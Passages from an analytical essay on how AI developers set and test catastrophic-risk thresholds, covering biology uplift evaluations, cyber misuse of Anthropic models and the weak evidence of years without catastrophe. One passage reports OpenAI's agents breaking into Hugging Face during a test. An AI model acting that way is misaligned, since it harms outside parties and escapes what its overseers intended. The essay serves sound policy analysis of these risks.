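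The reviewers reported that the model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly, sometimes misrepresented earlier research and made overconfident technical estimates. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4, and no expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. One more reviewer could noticeably change the results because the panel was so small and its ratings varied so much.

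In another exercise, by contrast, language models came fairly close to substituting for a specialist, at least on one defensive task that required no laboratory work. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic says the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, though the specialists still noticed details that the model missed.

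Most of the expert testing also used an earlier version of the model without safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse weaknesses than the final one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the evidence of inability. It has also applied the wider biology safeguards it chose for Mythos 5, even though it placed neither model above the threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), reports an exercise in which two leading experts tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. But they used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, while part of OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model could do for an expert, who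 would presumably ask better questions.

OpenAI also had the model carry out several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation, using harmless organisms. This relates to the other part of the Critical threshold, a model that can complete the whole process by itself. Turner quotes OpenAI as having no "indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift" on this test. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. It may well be useful for tracking progress, but without a pass mark the company can't use the result to rule anything out.

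Google also uses alert thresholds to deal with the uncertainty. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published documents. Google can therefore take precautions while still claiming that a model lacks the critical capability. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to make that claim in the 2025 biology cases.

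Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category as "information risks", which fits the evidence the company has relied on. In an earlier count by the research group Epoch AI, automatically graded questions made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Such tests are easy to compare across companies, but they measure what a model knows much better than what a person could do with it.

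### Deciding which tests count

Anthropic says in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers for a strong overall argument.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in its first policy, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on such assessments alone, Anthropic had already promised at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than that one.

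Flexibility lets a company stop relying on tests it no longer trusts. If Anthropic had committed in 2024 to a fixed list of tests, it might now have to treat scores it no longer believes in as decisive. But flexibility also lets a company see the results before deciding how much they matter. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. He thinks their recent release decisions have been good, but would still prefer them to keep commitments made in advance, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. A reasonable compromise would be to name the decisive tests shortly before each round of evaluation, when the company knows which tests are still informative but has not yet seen the scores.

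### Recorded misuse

A case of misuse is direct evidence against a threshold only if the developer had classified the model as below it and the model then contributed to harm on the scale the threshold covers. No case that Anthropic has disclosed meets both conditions.

Most of these cases involve cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a suspected state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out largely autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. In another, criminals with suspected links to the group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and gained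 access to systems holding tens of millions of airline passenger records.

These crimes are serious, but they fall far short of the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI calls severe harm, and even further short of the destabilisation of global systems that Anthropic has in mind. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which had a cyber rating that the attacks could contradict, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to include in the policy, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

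Anthropic reports cases in which individuals ran campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If so, attacks of this size no longer require a team of human experts, because a model can provide much of their skill. But Anthropic had no comparison group, so it can't tell how far the same people would have got with another company's model or with none. It found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from them, or the weaker models may have been good enough.

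In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. This case is different because no person intended the harm. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved, so the agents were running on a model without that rating. The break-in shows that a model can do real damage without meeting the Critical threshold. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had rated a model too low, because one break-in does not show the ability to attack many well-protected systems.

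There is much less evidence about biology. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic also found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts show that some people want such help, but they don't show whether a model below the threshold would have given them enough.

### Why years without a catastrophe prove little

Nobody has recorded a catastrophe caused by AI misuse since the first safety frameworks appeared in 2023. Such a catastrophe was unlikely over so short a period anyway, so its absence is weak evidence that the thresholds are in about the right place.

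If the true risk is 2% per decade, the top of the range that Mowshowitz reports from Anthropic, three years would pass without a catastrophe about 99.4% of the time. If badly placed thresholds had made the risk ten times higher, that would still happen about 93.5% of the time. For someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely, three years without a catastrophe should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 48%. Even at the higher risk, the chance of having had no catastrophe would stay above 5% for about 134 years.

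The months in which Anthropic's filters did not run on contractor traffic are a weak test too, even though 50,000 people could use the models without them. If one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon given the chance, a group of that size would include one only about 5% of the time. Anthropic's staff also read only a small number of transcripts, nearly all of them flagged by a model, so they could have missed something.

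Even a dangerous release might not lead to an attack for years. The Soviet facility at Stepnogorsk needed five years to produce its anthrax weapon, even with state resources. Mowshowitz points out that very few people want to cause such harm and most of them never act, so AI may make an attack possible long before anyone carries one out.

Safeguards also make the record of misuse harder to interpret. Companies add them to the models they are most worried about, so if nobody misuses those models catastrophically, the safeguards may have prevented it, or the models may never have been dangerous. Models that companies released without safeguards because they had judged them incapable would provide more useful evidence, but the number of serious attackers using them is probably tiny too.

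Smaller harms happen often enough for companies to learn from them whether a threshold is in the right place. Anthropic found many cyber operations in less than a year, so a company that set a threshold for attacks of that size would soon know if it was wrong. Google's tracked levels for lesser harms do not cover cyberattacks, the area where Google would learn soonest whether it had set them well.
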